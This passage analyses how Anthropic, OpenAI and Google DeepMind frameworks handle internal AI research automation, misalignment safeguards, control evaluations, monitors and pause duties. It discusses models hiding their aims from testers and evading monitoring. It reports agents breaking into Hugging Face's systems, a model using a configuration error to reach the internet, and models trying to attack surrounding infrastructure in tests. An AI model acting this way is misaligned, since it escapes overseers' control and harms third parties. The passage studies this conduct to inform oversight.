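Security measures keep a model away from outsiders, but a model that automates research works inside the company that built it. It writes training code, runs experiments and may help build the software that monitors other models. If it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developer did not intend, it could introduce flaws into any of this work. A rule that applies only to public release would not address this danger, because a company could judge a model too risky to sell and still use it for research.

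### Anthropic: from an affirmative case to Risk Reports

Anthropic's deployment standards mainly address misuse, and the company did not require a stronger standard for automated research. In RSP 2.0, Anthropic said it would refine the framework for future risks, such as an AI system that tries to subvert its operators' goals. The affirmative case was the only safeguard at the automated research threshold that addressed this risk.

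At first, Anthropic only expected to require "a strong affirmative case" about models pursuing misaligned goals, "made with accountability for both the reasoning and implementation". As with security, it put off specifying the details until a model reached the checkpoint.

In RSP 2.1, Anthropic wrote that at AI R&D-4 it "will develop" the case. The case must identify the most immediate and relevant risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. It must describe, "as relevant":

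- evidence of what the model can do;
- evidence about its alignment;
- safeguards, such as monitoring;
- the overall reasoning.

These kinds of evidence can partly substitute for one another. Anthropic needs less evidence that a model is aligned if the model is plainly too weak to get past the monitoring. For a model that could get past it, the argument depends mostly on alignment, which is harder to test because a capable model might behave well only when it detects signs of a test.

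The revision added a duty where there had been only an expectation. But Anthropic also removed the word "strong" and the phrase about accountability. The old phrase covered implementation as well as reasoning, so someone would presumably have been accountable for whether the monitoring worked as described. The new wording also focuses the case on the most immediate risks, which may exclude slower ones, such as a model that gradually influences how its successors are trained.

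At AI R&D-5, Anthropic still only "expected" to require a case. This makes little difference for a model that can also do an entry-level researcher's job, because AI R&D-4 already requires a case for it. Only the expectation would cover a model that greatly accelerated research but couldn't do that job.

Anthropic did not say how it would judge whether an affirmative case was good enough, which left the meaning of "acceptable" to the company's judgment. In its summary of how it assesses safeguards, Anthropic asks whether the ASL-3 deployment measures withstand persistent attempts at misuse and whether the weights are highly protected against non-state attackers, but it gives no comparable test for the affirmative case.

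In February 2026, RSP 3.0 made Risk Reports the main place for this kind of argument. According to Anthropic, a Risk Report explains how a model's capabilities, the ways it might cause harm and the safeguards in use fit together, and assesses the overall risk. The company saw its May 2025 Safeguards Report as an early version of a Risk Report and had found it useful for understanding the risks internally.

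Parts of the obligation became stricter. Anthropic must publish the reports on a schedule, with some redactions. Previously, it owed an affirmative case only when a model reached a threshold or the company could not rule out that it had. In certain circumstances, the reports also need external review by people who know AI safety research well and have no major conflicts of interest. These reviewers see the report with few or no redactions, and their review is public. In February 2026, Anthropic said that its current models did not yet require this review, but that it was already running pilots.

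The main loss is the requirement for Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. An affirmative case that admitted otherwise would have failed. Risk Reports are meant to discuss any gaps between Anthropic's safeguards and the stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry, so a report can describe a large gap and still meet the requirement. This makes it easier for the company to be candid.

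Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. Its thresholds had proved more ambiguous than it expected, the political climate was hostile to regulation, and one company would find the strictest requirements very hard to meet alone. The third reason applies well to security against states but less well to the affirmative case, since a company can write an argument about its own model without its competitors' help. But it may be unable to reach the required conclusion honestly if nobody yet knows how to verify a model's goals.

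Anthropic put some of its plans for internal use of its models in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI". Another is to introduce systematic measures to ensure that its model Claude follows its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Anthropic calls these public goals, not hard commitments, and promises to grade its progress openly.

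### OpenAI: a general rule and a short list

Under the Beta, OpenAI could deploy a model only if its "post-mitigation" risk score was medium or lower. The company would determine this score by repeating its dangerous-capability tests on the model with safeguards in place.

The method was awkward for AI research because a model became High in Model Autonomy through its skill at that work. To lower the score to medium, OpenAI would have had to make the model worse at the work it wanted the model to do, or rely on another measure, such as limiting access to trusted parties, an option the Beta mentioned. The rule referred to deployment in general and did not separately mention use by OpenAI's own researchers.

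In version 2, OpenAI called this method of repeating the tests "flawed" and replaced it with a Safeguards Report. The report lists the ways a deployment could lead to severe harm, matches safeguards to each, gives evidence that they work and estimates the remaining risk. OpenAI also noted that reducing risk does not generally require reducing capability. This principle suits research automation better, since close monitoring could make a model safer without making it a worse researcher.

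The Beta's most direct requirement on misalignment applied at the Critical level, where OpenAI wanted "dependable evidence" that a model was aligned enough not to begin Critical-level tasks "unless explicitly instructed to do so". A forum post on the Beta, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, argued that OpenAI would eventually need to say what evidence would suffice. It added that once a scheming model could cause a catastrophe, companies should be using good control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold against a model that is trying to defeat them.

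The requirement was also weak for AI research because OpenAI's staff would routinely instruct such a model to do research. Evidence that it never began research on its own would therefore show little about whether it did the assigned research honestly.

In version 2, OpenAI replaced the sentence with a requirement that its approach to Critical models be robust to misalignment and to malicious people inside or outside the company. The requirement covers more than the old sentence, but OpenAI has not yet specified the safeguards that would meet it.

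#### What a High research model needs

Version 2 has a table of safeguards for each category. At High, OpenAI lists the following:

| Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Required | Required before external deployment | Not listed |
| Cybersecurity | Required | Required for external deployment | Required for large-scale internal deployment |
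| AI self-improvement | Required | Not listed | Not listed |

On a narrow reading, the entry for self-improvement lists every safeguard required, so OpenAI may deploy a model rated High in this category, inside or outside the company, once its security is adequate. OpenAI listed the other safeguards where it wanted them, so their absence here looks deliberate. Its account of the risk also supports this reading, because it describes no direct route to severe harm from self-improvement at High, only an early sign of acceleration and a need to prepare for Critical.

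On a broad reading, the general rule for High systems also covers self-improvement. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* repeats that these systems must have safeguards that sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm before deployment, and it makes no exception for self-improvement. OpenAI calls the table's entries "guidelines" and offers its examples of misalignment safeguards for High capability in any Tracked Category. The framework also covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, so "deployment" can't mean public release alone.

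The misalignment report that OpenAI suggests under Long-range Autonomy would also apply to High research models, which gives the broad reading some further support. But the report is only a "potential response", and OpenAI defers decisions about safeguards for internal deployment until the category matures.

The readings differ less than they seem to, because even the broad one probably commits OpenAI to an assessment but not to any particular safeguard against misalignment. The general rule covers only "the associated risk", and OpenAI has described so little direct risk from High self-improvement that it could write a Safeguards Report, conclude that there was not much to reduce, and deploy the model with security controls alone. That conclusion would be hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own definition of High, under which a capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm.

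OpenAI therefore either dropped or loosened the Beta's deployment safeguards for models rated High for AI research capability. On the broad reading, the safeguards still apply, but OpenAI decides whether they are sufficient and no longer has to bring a model's score down to medium.

OpenAI justifies the cybersecurity entry by saying that a model able to evade monitoring could undermine control of every other risk. The same reasoning applies to research models, which might not have to break into the monitoring system because staff may ask them to work on its code. OpenAI mentions long-range autonomy when it describes the cybersecurity risk but not when it lists the safeguard, so it is unclear whether a High cybersecurity model without such autonomy needs protection against misalignment.

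In practice, a model as useful as a mid-career research engineer may well also be High in cybersecurity, and would then need misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use. But that requirement would depend on its hacking ability rather than its research ability.

#### What misalignment safeguards would have to show

OpenAI lists five claims that could support the conclusion that a possibly misaligned model is safe. At least one claim must hold for each plausible route to severe harm. The last column below is this report's own assessment.

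| Claim | Possible evidence | Difficulty with an automated researcher |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot carry out the harm autonomously | Tests of long-range autonomy | The job itself requires a good deal of autonomy |
| It has sound values | Red-teaming for deception; a clean record in earlier use | A capable model may hide its aims |
| It follows instructions | Large-scale use in realistic settings | Research instructions leave many choices open |
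| Oversight catches harmful actions | Testers train a hostile agent and see whether monitors detect it | The model may write more code than people can review |
| The system blocks harmful actions | Attempts by the model to bypass weaker versions of the controls | Research needs access to code, data and computers |

The test with a hostile agent is especially useful because it does not require knowing the real model's intentions. If the monitors catch an agent trained to cause harm, they have a good chance of catching a model of similar ability that does so unprompted. OpenAI also suggests requiring human approval for some actions and logging every action in a database that nobody can edit. It presents all of these measures as illustrations and says many of the techniques need further research.

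### Google DeepMind: from general release to high-risk internal use

Google DeepMind came closest to a direct rule on internal use by widening its review of safety cases. In each version, the company's governance body must approve certain deployments of a model that has reached a research CCL.

| Version | Deployments that need approval |
|---|---|
| FSF 2.0 | General availability |
| FSF 3.0 | External deployment and large-scale internal deployment |
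| FSF 3.1 | External deployment and high-risk internal deployment |

In FSF 2.0, the safety case had to show that safeguards had reduced the severe risks from a model's critical capabilities to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind introduced the process because it believed all critical capabilities warranted it. But the safety case was required only before general availability, which excluded limited external releases and internal use. The company could therefore have used a fully automated researcher on every project without a safety case. The suggested safeguards, such as filters and fine-tuning, were also designed mainly to prevent misuse by a model's users.

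FSF 2.0's section on deceptive alignment included a stricter standard. Google DeepMind wrote that developers should show that the risk would be low enough "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". They could argue that the model was incapable of this, or that a control evaluation had shown automated monitoring to be adequate. Google DeepMind presented this as advice to AI developers about an approach still being developed, and did not tie it to the research thresholds.

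#### The extension to internal use

FSF 3.0 added a review before large-scale internal deployment of a model at a research CCL. Suggested safeguards now included monitoring, auditing, alignment training and limits on what the model can access. Google DeepMind also began to consider whether the model could get around the safeguards and whether there was any evidence that it tended to misbehave. The framework lists the weaker safeguards on other companies' models as a factor in safety cases for misuse, but not in those for research.

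iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported the reason for the extension. These models could cause harm through misuse, and also through "undirected action" as they became part of AI development.

The new duty fits poorly with the lower research threshold. A model reaches that CCL only after people have used it to accelerate AI development, which would normally require large-scale internal use. If the company prepares a safety case only after a model reaches the CCL, the deployment that caused the acceleration will already have happened, and the review could cover only later deployments.

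Google DeepMind can avoid this by acting early. Under FSF 3.0, the company determines whether a model "has met or will meet" a CCL, and an alert threshold should prompt a response plan beforehand. The problem is also smaller at the higher CCL, which depends on what a model can do. But at the lower CCL, the safety case will be ready in time only if the company correctly predicts the acceleration.

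FSF 3.0 weakened the separate approach to misalignment. Google DeepMind removed the passage on control evaluations and changed its description of automated monitoring of a model's reasoning from "an effective mitigation" in FSF 2.0 to "one possible mitigation".

#### From large-scale to high-risk

In FSF 3.1, Google DeepMind replaced "large scale" with "high-risk" in its description of internal deployments. It defines a high-risk internal deployment as a release to Google employees for uses that could enable severe threats. Its examples of such uses are building internal security infrastructure and automating machine learning R&D.

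The new test is based on what the model is used for rather than how many people use it. This is an improvement for research automation, since a small team could do serious harm by letting a misaligned model rewrite security software, while thousands of employees can use a model to summarize meetings without much danger.

If every researcher at Google used a coding assistant, that would probably have counted as a large-scale deployment under FSF 3.0. Under FSF 3.1, the company could argue that the assistant helps with research but does not automate it. The change therefore strengthened the duty for small but dangerous projects and may have weakened it for widespread assistance. Google DeepMind's list of changes in FSF 3.1 does not mention the new wording.

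#### The lower tier for stealth and situational awareness

FSF 3.1 also created duties for models below the research thresholds. A model reaches the new Tracked Capability Level if it is capable enough at stealth and situational awareness that the company cannot rule out a significant loss of human control. Tracked levels concern "significant" harm rather than the severe harm covered by CCLs.

A model at this level needs approval, but not a full safety case, before external or high-risk internal deployment. The approval is based on an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards. Google DeepMind may add safeguards after its periodic assessments, including monitoring the model's reasoning. This is a new obligation, since the misalignment levels in FSF 3.0 were only illustrative. frontierrisk named the tracked levels among the version's main improvements.

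Google DeepMind can accept the risk if it finds either that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough or that the model is "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. The second finding is less reliable at this threshold. A model reaches the tracked level because it may be able to evade oversight, so it may also be able to hide its tendencies from testers. FSF 2.0 had avoided this problem by advising developers to assume that the model was trying to undermine control.

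Google DeepMind also removed FSF 3.0's second illustrative level. A model would have reached that level when monitoring its outputs, including its written reasoning, could no longer rule out a significant loss of control. The company had no safeguard ready for that level and described the problem as a matter for research. FSF 3.1 has no separate threshold for when monitoring stops working, although the periodic assessments should consider how well the defences perform.

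Google DeepMind does not restrict training at either the tracked level or the research CCLs. It requires acceptable deployment safeguards only for external and high-risk internal deployment, "not further development". Deployment and development may be hard to separate in automated research, because using a model to help train its successor is part of developing that successor.

### Measures beyond security and deployment

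Google DeepMind listed a "broader approach" to research automation as future work in FSF 2.0, but later versions did not provide one. FSF 3.0 dropped the list of future work, and both FSF 3.0 and FSF 3.1 still have only two categories of safeguard, security and deployment.

The omission matters more after FSF 3.0, in which Google DeepMind made society's reduced ability to manage AI risks its main concern about research automation. A safety case can show that one company's model is under control, but it does not help a regulator or another laboratory keep up with AI risks. The closest provision to such help is an aim, already in FSF 2.0, to share information with governments if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

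OpenAI's table of safeguards has a similar gap. OpenAI commits to contributing to better cyberdefence policies when a model reaches the High level in cybersecurity, and to public policy and pandemic preparedness when one reaches the Critical level in biology. It lists no such contribution for self-improvement at either level.

One goal in Anthropic's Roadmap that might help is a set of policy proposals for a "regulatory ladder", with requirements that would rise with risk. The goal is not binding, and the proposals would have an effect only if governments adopted them. In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that government action on AI safety had been slow despite three years of rapid advances in AI.

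## Duties to pause, and the exceptions for competitors' conduct

All three companies' first frameworks provided for stopping development of a model that the company could not protect well enough. The wording varied in strength, and all three later changed it.

| Version | What the developer wrote about stopping | Effect of the revision |
|---|---|---|
| RSP 1.0 | A commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment if safeguards lagged | First version |
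| Preparedness Framework Beta | Only models at "high" post-mitigation risk or below "can be developed further" | First version |
| FSF 1.0 | "would put on hold" deployment or development, or adopt additional protocols | First version |
| FSF 2.0 | A response plan "may involve putting" either of them "on hold" | Loosened |
| Preparedness Framework 2 | "halt further development" at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Firmer verb, easier restart |
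| RSP 2.2 | "will pause training" until ASL-3 security is in place and sufficient | Specified in detail |
| FSF 3.0 | No sentence about a hold in the section on response plans | Dropped |
| RSP 3.0 | No promise to pause regardless of competitors | Made conditional |
| RSP 3.1 | Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it appropriate | Clarified |

"Will", "would" and "halt" commit a company to act, while "may" only describes an option the company would have without any framework. Even a firmly worded duty to pause can be weak if it covers little of the company's work or if the company can easily meet the condition for restarting.

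In version 1.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), Google DeepMind said it "would put on hold" further deployment or development if safeguards were not ready in time. It could adopt additional protocols instead, so it never promised to stop in every case. FSF 2.0 said that a response plan "may involve" a hold, and FSF 3.0 omitted that sentence from its section on response plans.

Google DeepMind's framework still implies some limit, since it lists conditions for accepting a model's risk and the company presumably would not go ahead with a model that failed them. But the condition about deployment safeguards does not cover further development, so the company could keep training a model that had reached a research CCL, provided the weights were secure.

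### Anthropic's duty to pause under RSP 2.2

Anthropic described its 2023 policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. Section 6.2 of RSP 2.2 explains how this commitment applied when a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not immediately put in place.

Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. These had to give the same assurance as the required safeguards but be quicker to set up. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve them and would share their plan with the board. Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to go further and withdraw a model or delete its weights.

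Under a separate clause, Anthropic would not train models with "comparable or greater capabilities" while an existing model lacked the ASL-3 security it needed. It would compare each new model with the existing one during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and pause training when the new model's effective compute matched the existing one's. Anthropic also promised to warn staff that such pauses might happen and to run exercises to prepare for them.

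The clause imposed a real but narrow duty. Because Anthropic made the comparison during pretraining, the clause did not clearly stop it from improving an existing model through reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Section 6.2 also covered only ASL-3. Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security at AI R&D-5, but it wrote no matching clause for a model that lacked it, so only the general commitment not to train models without adequate safeguards applied.

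The clause was also unlikely to require a pause at AI R&D-4 after May 2025, when Anthropic began applying ASL-3 safeguards, because a model that could replace a junior researcher would normally have had the required security already. A pause was still possible at the higher levels, for which Anthropic had not written the standards.

### The promise to define the next level first

Anthropic's promise in RSP 1.0 to define each level's evaluations in advance could also delay training. The tests for ASL-4 had to exist by the time the company built an ASL-3 model, so if work on them fell behind, training would have to wait.

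When Anthropic dropped this promise in RSP 2.1, it argued that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". That fairly describes the policy after RSP 2.0, under which a model could need ASL-3 security because of its research ability but only ASL-2 safeguards for deployment. It was therefore no longer clear what "the next level" meant.

But Anthropic could have kept the promise by restating it for each domain. For example, it could have promised to describe the safeguards for AI R&D-5 before training a model that reached AI R&D-4. The remaining deadline falls just before Anthropic trains or deploys a model at the relevant threshold, which gives much less warning.

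The timing also invites suspicion. Anthropic withdrew the promise on 31 March 2025 and began applying ASL-3 safeguards in May, so the ASL-4 evaluations were about to fall due. RSP 2.1 did set higher thresholds for research and for weapons, which was part of the promise's purpose. But the safeguards remained unwritten, and in February 2026 Anthropic still called its higher ASLs "largely undefined".

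### Why Anthropic ended the unilateral promise

Anthropic had promised to pause regardless of what competitors did, but it ended that promise with RSP 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to pursue "regardless of what others do" from a more ambitious set that it recommends to the whole industry.

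In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic said it had hoped that the old policy's fixed requirements would make its own staff build safeguards sooner, and that other companies would adopt similar policies. It judged that both had largely happened. Its staff had developed better classifiers for blocking dangerous content to meet the ASL-3 deployment standard, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own frameworks.

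Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would convince other companies and governments of the danger. This mostly did not happen, partly because the company often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold or only come close. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

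Anthropic had expected governments to help with safeguards that a single company could not manage, but it now doubted that this help would come in time. For example, it cited RAND's judgment that SL5 security is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

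These are good reasons to doubt that a pause by Anthropic would persuade anyone else, but weaker reasons for Anthropic not to pause. The old policy still worked inside the company when tests were ambiguous, because Anthropic treated a model it was unsure about as if it had crossed the threshold. The RAND example also concerns the top-priority operations of the strongest states, and it was not clear that ASL-4 security, Anthropic's minimum at AI R&D-5, required protection against those.

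The success of ASL-3 also counts against the change, because by Anthropic's own account, staff built the classifiers to comply with a requirement. The company hopes the public goals in its new Frontier Safety Roadmap will create similar pressure. By April 2026 it had met two of them, launching a set of ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on data retention. Both may be useful, but meeting them doesn't show whether a goal can delay a model that is otherwise ready.

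A better argument for the rewrite is that Anthropic no longer expected to be able to keep the old promise. If a company is going to break a promise the first time it is hard to keep, governments and the public are better off knowing beforehand, since they might otherwise rely on it and neglect other precautions. Critics can reply that a promise to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company most, which is when competitors are close behind. A duty that lapses in that situation would apply mainly when waiting would do the company little harm.

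The condition about a lead may seldom be met. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Whether Anthropic has any duty to pause could then depend on whether it considers a lead of a few months "significant".

### A freedom to pause, and its use

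In RSP 3.1, Anthropic added that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, "even if not required by the RSP", and said this had already been true under RSP 3.0. The addition clarifies that the policy does not forbid extra caution, but it creates no duty to pause.

Anthropic soon used this freedom when Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that it would delay pretraining its latest model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while it improved security and alignment. According to WPXI, he said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

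The delay is evidence that a company may slow down without a binding promise, but without one, outsiders lose a public standard for when training can resume. Under RSP 2.2, Anthropic could resume training once it had implemented a public security standard and found it sufficient for the model, whereas in January 2027 it can resume when it is satisfied.

### OpenAI: from a risk score to a halt

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (Beta) used the post-mitigation score to limit development as well as deployment. OpenAI committed that, by the time a model reached Critical without safeguards, it would have enough safeguards in place to bring the score down to High. Until they were in place, it could continue work that made models safer, but could continue work that made them more capable only if it could reasonably assure itself that this was safe. It called pausing "the last resort (but potentially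 necessary)".

In version 2, OpenAI wrote more bluntly that it would "halt further development" of a model at Critical in any of the three Tracked Categories until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It removed the exemption for safety work and the remark about a last resort. Read literally, the clause would stop even training intended to make the model safer.

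Version 2 also made the halt easier to end. Under the Beta, safeguards had to bring the risk down first. Under version 2, the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" what it needs, whereas Anthropic's pause lasted until it had "implemented" its standard. A company can write a specification in days but may need a year to implement it. OpenAI's general rule that Critical models need sufficient safeguards during development partly fills this gap. But OpenAI judges which safeguards are sufficient, whereas employees could have seen for themselves whether development had halted.

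### What OpenAI halted in 2026

The clause has been tested with only one model, Astra, and that was in cybersecurity. The entries for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement differ by one word that does not affect the meaning, so the case is good evidence of how OpenAI understands "halt".

OpenAI stopped some work because of Astra's capabilities and some because of an incident involving another unreleased model. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation, agents running that other model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

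| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| After the July incident | Stopped frontier models in research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored this case by case |
| By mid-August | Paused RL training on its latest models intended for deployment, for two weeks |
| 7 August | Paused Astra activities that did not meet stricter security controls |
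| 18 August | Still held back its largest planned RL run and many Astra workloads |
| 28 August | Restarted the large RL run under new requirements |
| 1 September | Named Astra Critical; still held back some smaller experimental runs |

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused only the internal activities that did not yet meet its strengthened controls, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and better protection of the weights. Eleven days later, OpenAI confirmed that some training and evaluation of Astra met the new requirements, while "a significant number of workloads" remained paused. It moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first, much as the deleted exemption in the Beta would have allowed.

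Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as the framework required. But the framework uses the word "halt", so slowing down would comply only if the clause did not yet apply or OpenAI had already met the condition for continuing.

OpenAI could argue in two ways that it complied. It has no general rule that a doubtful model counts as Critical, so the clause may have begun to apply only on 1 September, when the company made the designation. By then it had described the safeguards it required, so it had no reason to halt. Alternatively, the clause applied from 7 August, but the controls announced that day counted as the specified standard, so the duty to halt ended immediately. OpenAI fell short only if the clause applied from 7 August and those controls did not amount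 to a Critical standard. In that case, it should have stopped all development of Astra for up to 25 days.

The cause of the two-week pause is also unclear. In August OpenAI attributed it to both the incident and the evidence about Astra. In September OpenAI attributed it to the incident and the need to harden its training infrastructure. On either account, at most part of the pause was an application of the Critical clause.

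#### The standard OpenAI specified

The closest thing to a published Critical standard is a passage in *Path to Astra* headed "Safeguards required for critical capabilities". OpenAI wrote that its safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from exploiting unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or attacking hardened targets from start to finish. The model must also meet a very high standard of alignment. Both during internal development and after release, the safeguards must quickly detect and contain any misaligned action that could cause significant harm.

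OpenAI did not say in advance what results would be good enough to meet these aims. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulated tests designed to tempt the models to attack surrounding infrastructure when a task was too hard, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. Both results suggest improvement, but a reader cannot tell whether OpenAI decided what was good enough before or after seeing them.

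OpenAI was more exact about when to stop an individual run. In August it described automated monitors that follow a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use, and estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert staff, who have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If staff cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Pausing a run is a narrower duty than halting development, but an auditor could check from the logs whether staff had followed it.

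By then, OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The framework's rule on halting first mattered at almost the same time.

In September OpenAI paused training of its most capable models for the second time in three months, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. In November OpenAI wrote that it pauses training or holds back models, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

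OpenAI has shown that it will stop valuable work, and its account of "great cost and delays to frontier research" is believable. However, its broadest stops followed visible accidents, while the announcement by itself about a capability threshold led to a more selective pause.

### What the Astra case suggests for self-improvement

A selective pause makes sense for cyber capabilities because OpenAI can cut a model's connection to the outside systems it might attack and let other work continue. At the Critical threshold for self-improvement, the danger is that research moves too fast for people to oversee. A model that runs experiments in a sealed cluster may speed up research just as much as one with internet access. If OpenAI again paused only the workloads that failed its security controls, it could leave most of that danger in place.

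The clause also does not specify which model's development must halt. If it covers only the model that has reached Critical, OpenAI could stop training that model and use it to build a successor, which is the activity that made it Critical. OpenAI's general rules would still require safeguards before the model's internal deployment, but the halt would accomplish little unless it also covered what the model was helping to develop.

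An exemption for safety work, which OpenAI in effect restored for Astra, would also be harder to limit. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it a better researcher too, and the model doing the safety research would be the one whose development OpenAI had halted.

OpenAI took 25 days to go from "cannot rule out" to a published description of the required safeguards. Its lagging indicator for Critical self-improvement is progress at five times the 2024 pace. At that speed, 25 days would bring about as much progress as four months did in 2024 (author's arithmetic). OpenAI would need to have its standard ready before reaching the threshold, because if it wrote the standard afterwards while some work continued, the research would advance well before the standard was ready.

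The case is also somewhat encouraging, because OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the Critical threshold, although its framework did not clearly require that. If it did the same for self-improvement, it would respond before several months of fivefold acceleration had passed. But the tests that worried it in August involved finding and exploiting software flaws, which a model either does or does not do. It will be harder to agree that a model might be a "superhuman research-scientist agent".

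### The exceptions for competitors' conduct

A pause may do less good if a competitor continues without safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI each wrote an exception for this situation, but on different terms.

| | Anthropic, RSP 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| What the competitor has done | Passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards, creating a serious risk for the world | Developed or released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
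| Proof | None specified | OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" it |
| Effect on overall risk | Anthropic expects its own added risk to be small | The change must not meaningfully increase overall risk |
| Lowest permitted safeguards | None specified | More protective than the competitor's |
| Openness | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including Anthropic's models | Announce the adjustment and share information to support the comparison |
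| Further duty | Invest significantly in pressing the US government to act | None specified |

Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower" its safeguards, and OpenAI wrote that it "could adjust" its own, so neither company promised to do so. OpenAI's exception is stricter in most respects, because Anthropic's allowed it to act on a forecast about a competitor and, in principle, to reduce its safeguards below the competitor's. But only Anthropic promised to work for regulation that would make the exception unnecessary.

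Either exception might also remove a duty to pause. Anthropic's duty to pause depended on its security requirements, so lowering them could have allowed training to continue. OpenAI lists "halt further development" under the safeguard guidelines for each threshold, which suggests that it could adjust the halt too.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient. Among other factors, the group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" by reviewing other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with public evidence of their safeguards. None of the exception's conditions expressly applies to this judgment, so OpenAI might accept weaker safeguards because of a competitor without announcing an adjustment.

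Google DeepMind has no comparable footnote or list of conditions. It has treated security as a problem for the whole field since FSF 2.0, and in FSF 3.0 it made comparison with similar models part of its ordinary test of adequate security, so it does not need an exception to take competitors' conduct into account.

### Whether one company's restraint helps

The case for these exceptions begins with marginal risk, the risk that a company adds to what already exists. If a competitor has released a model without safeguards that helps people make a biological weapon, a terrorist can use that one, and a second such model may add little risk. Anthropic relied on this reasoning when it wrote in its footnote that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small".

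The reasoning works less well for automated research. Suppose that a company running a misaligned researcher without good safeguards has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. If a second company does the same and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one disaster rises to 19% (author's arithmetic, with illustrative figures), so the second company adds nearly as much risk as the first. The added risk would be smaller if the same flaw would defeat both companies. But a model that might sabotage work inside one company is a separate danger from a similar model inside another, and it remains dangerous even if the competitor is careless.

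If the risks largely add up, OpenAI would meaningfully increase the overall risk by lowering its safeguards, so its exception would seldom be available for self-improvement. The condition that overall risk not meaningfully increase would then be a substantial protection, provided OpenAI applied it this way.

Another argument for the exceptions is that a careful company that stops may lose influence to a less careful one. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first, but he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. WPXI reported that he considered even a six-week delay "substantial" because American companies are so close to one another and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

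This argument is stronger against a long pause by one company than against a short one. Anthropic and OpenAI both accepted delays in 2026 without waiting for their competitors. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, less than two weeks after its stock market debut. One day of trading so soon after a debut proves little about the eventual cost, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

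Critics could also object that each exception weakens the others. If one company protected its automated researcher badly, OpenAI might lower its own safeguards to just above that company's level. Under the footnote in RSP 2.2, Anthropic could then have pointed to two competitors with weak safeguards instead of one, and Google DeepMind could call its security adequate because it matched the others'. The least careful developer would then have set the level of safeguards for every company, even though each was following its own framework.

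OpenAI's conditions are a partial answer, since it must keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's and explain the change publicly. Supporters can add that the exceptions deter carelessness, because a company gains less by cutting safeguards if its competitors can respond. But this works only if the careless company expects to be found out. While a developer is using a model only for internal research, outsiders may not know what it can do, and they know even less about its safeguards.

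InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited its training pause as a costly decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. If OpenAI cannot tell what standards others apply, it would struggle to "rigorously confirm" that a competitor's safeguards were weaker. Read strictly, that condition might prevent OpenAI from using the exception even when a competitor was careless.

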